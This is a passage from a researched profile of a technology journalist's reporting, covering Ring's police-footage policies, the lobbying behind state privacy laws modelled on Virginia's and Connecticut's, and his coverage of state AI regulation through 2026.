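Ring has changed its policy on voluntary requests twice since the story. It had once let police send requests straight to customers' inboxes, and later made them post the requests publicly in its Neighbors app, which nearly 2,350 police departments had joined by 2023. In January 2024, it said it would stop handling requests without a warrant. The EFF called this a victory in a long fight but warned that police could still approach camera owners directly.

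The police had first reached Larkin that way, by telephone, and the new policy did not affect warrants either, so it would have changed nothing in his case. There is no evidence that Ng's article prompted the policy, and the EFF and others had been pressing Ring for years.

Ring reversed the policy in 2025, after its founder, Jamie Siminoff, returned to the company. In September it introduced Community Requests, which lets police ask for footage through the app again. Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, reviews the requests and stores what customers send. According to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes*, officers must have an active case number and specify a time period, and they cannot see who ignored a request. That last rule protects people who don't want to refuse the police openly, but an officer who gets no answer can still go to a judge for the footage.

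Ring can also release footage without a warrant or consent when it decides there is an emergency. It told Markey it had done so 11 times in the first half of 2022. Customers can turn on end-to-end encryption, which keeps Ring from viewing the video and leaves it little to hand over. Ring has offered the setting since 2021, but it is off by default.

### How Virginia's privacy law spread

In the Ring story, Ng called Virginia's privacy law "industry-backed". He and Todd Feathers had reported at The Markup that its first draft came from an Amazon lobbyist. By the time he was at Politico, the law had become the model that technology companies wanted other states to copy.

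Zeng and colleagues trace the model to a bill that failed in Washington State in 2019. The bill borrowed from European privacy law, but lobbyists narrowed the rights it gave consumers, and a Microsoft policy director crossed out sections of the final draft. Virginia's legislators took up the approach in January 2021 and passed a law by early March. The law lets people opt out of certain uses of their data, defines "sensitive" data narrowly, and leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, so individuals cannot sue.

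At a committee hearing, the Virginia bill's sponsor, Dave Marsden, introduced an expert from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, as "not advocating for any position or any industry". He mentioned that the forum had "some corporate funding", but not that Amazon was one of the funders or that Amazon had referred him to the forum.

Connecticut produced a version that Democrats found easier to accept. Its Senate majority leader, Bob Duff, proposed a bill in 2020 that would have let people sue, and found the hearing room full of lobbyists. That bill and a revised one both failed. Another senator, James Maroney, got a law passed in 2022 after compromising with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, the industry group Ng and Feathers had written about. Consumer Reports supported the law only to prevent a weaker one.

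Lobbyists then promoted Connecticut's law in Democratic states and Virginia's or Utah's in Republican ones, according to advocates and legislators interviewed for The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield*. Connecticut's model had the benefit of the state's liberal reputation, but R.J. Cross of the advocacy group PIRG said it and Virginia's were "not fundamentally that different".

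Politico covered this campaign at least twice. It published one story in February 2023, which Slashdot summarised in *The Raucous Battle Over Americans' Online Privacy is Landing on States*. Color of Change cites another, "The man quietly rewriting American privacy law", in its guide to the industry's tactics. Ng probably wrote both, since they fit his beat, but neither Slashdot nor Color of Change names the reporter.

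That February story described how advocates responded with a template of their own, the federal bill that had just failed. Legislators in Massachusetts and Illinois proposed versions of it, and Democrats in Indiana drew on it to strengthen a pending bill. Advocates mainly wanted data minimisation, a rule that a company may collect only what it needs to provide its service. Color of Change says the industry's model lets a company collect whatever it likes if its privacy policy discloses it.

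Their results were mixed. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that limits collection and bans the sale of sensitive data. In Maine, a bill with similar limits attracted 256 lobbying reports, more than the state budget did. A rival bill, drafted with help from a Meta lobbyist, followed the Virginia and Connecticut models. The legislature passed neither. In June 2025, Oregon banned the sale of precise location data, a trade Ng had investigated at The Markup. Zeng and colleagues write that no state passed an industry-written privacy bill that year.

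The lobbyists argue for uniform rules, a case Ng and Feathers had already reported. David Edmonson of TechNet told The Record that the patchwork of state laws was "having a chilling effect on our economy". Carl Szabo of NetChoice, another industry group, said small businesses could not afford to comply with many conflicting laws. *2024 State Landscape* (2024), from a third group, CCIA, argues that New England needs matching laws because people there often cross state lines. Kingman said his coalition wanted "clear rights" for consumers wherever they lived.

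Some legislators found this persuasive. Marjorie Smith, a Democrat who worked on New Hampshire's bill, thought it made sense for states to pass similar laws while Congress did nothing. Sara Love, a Maryland Democrat, accepted the argument at first, but then considered that the same companies already adjust to different rules in Europe. Her reply is convincing for Google or Amazon but less so for the kind of small shop Szabo described, which has never had to think about European law.

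The history could also be read more generously than as "capture", the word Zeng and colleagues use. Privacy bills are technical, and part-time legislators with few staff often want a template. Even Daniel Zolnikov, the Montana Republican who caught lobbyists backing different models in different states, said he was open to starting from another state's text.

### From privacy to AI

Ng had reported on artificial intelligence since CNET, mostly as a tool for surveillance (facial recognition) or for judging people (the hiring software he wrote about at The Markup). At Politico he also began covering which laws apply to it.

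His clearest piece on this is an interview with Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. Benton Institute's *5 questions for Erie Meyer* summarises the interview and credits it to Ng. The interview dates from 2025 or later, because Meyer discusses whether DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, was making the government more efficient. DOGE had taken over the US Digital Service, which Meyer helped found.

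Meyer told Ng that existing consumer protection laws already apply to AI and explained how chatbots could violate financial regulations. For example, if the law forbids a lender to mislead a borrower about a fee, it makes little difference whether an employee or a chatbot made the false statement. On this view, regulators don't need to wait for Congress to pass an AI law if they are willing to enforce existing ones.

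Ng continued to cover privacy. The Benton Institute also credits him with a January 2025 story about federal workers who feared that the new Trump administration would scrap a planned safeguard against online harassment.

Older laws do not cover everything that worries legislators, and by 2026 many states were writing new ones. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a dispute much like the one over privacy. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that had them. The White House also urged Congress to preempt state laws it disagreed with. Congress had not done so by June 2026, and there was no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld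 money.

States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Six states, including Colorado, Connecticut and Idaho, passed laws on how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. Connecticut's law bars companion chatbots from talking to anyone under 18 unless the company has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behaviour and gives parents some control. Many of the state proposals would also require companies to keep private what people tell a chatbot, so they fall within an ordinary privacy beat.

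Colorado scaled back a law on another subject Ng had covered. The law, passed in 2024, was meant to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 the state replaced much of it with a requirement to tell people when AI influences a decision about them. In Utah, a bill on advanced AI developers stalled after the White House told legislators it was "categorically opposed". Levy reported these events for the AP. The Meyer interview is the only AI policy story at Politico that independent sources credit to Ng by name.

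### Morning Tech and his job title

Ng has also contributed to Morning Tech, Politico's technology policy newsletter. Politico listed him as a contributor in February 2024 and again in November 2025, when he was not the lead author. In late October, Politico had chosen Katherine Long to anchor the newsletter, according to Roush (2025), *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*.

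The computing association USENIX listed Ng as a "privacy reporter at POLITICO" when he spoke at one of its conferences in 2023. The newsletter credit shows he was still writing about technology for Politico more than two years later, but his title may have changed since.
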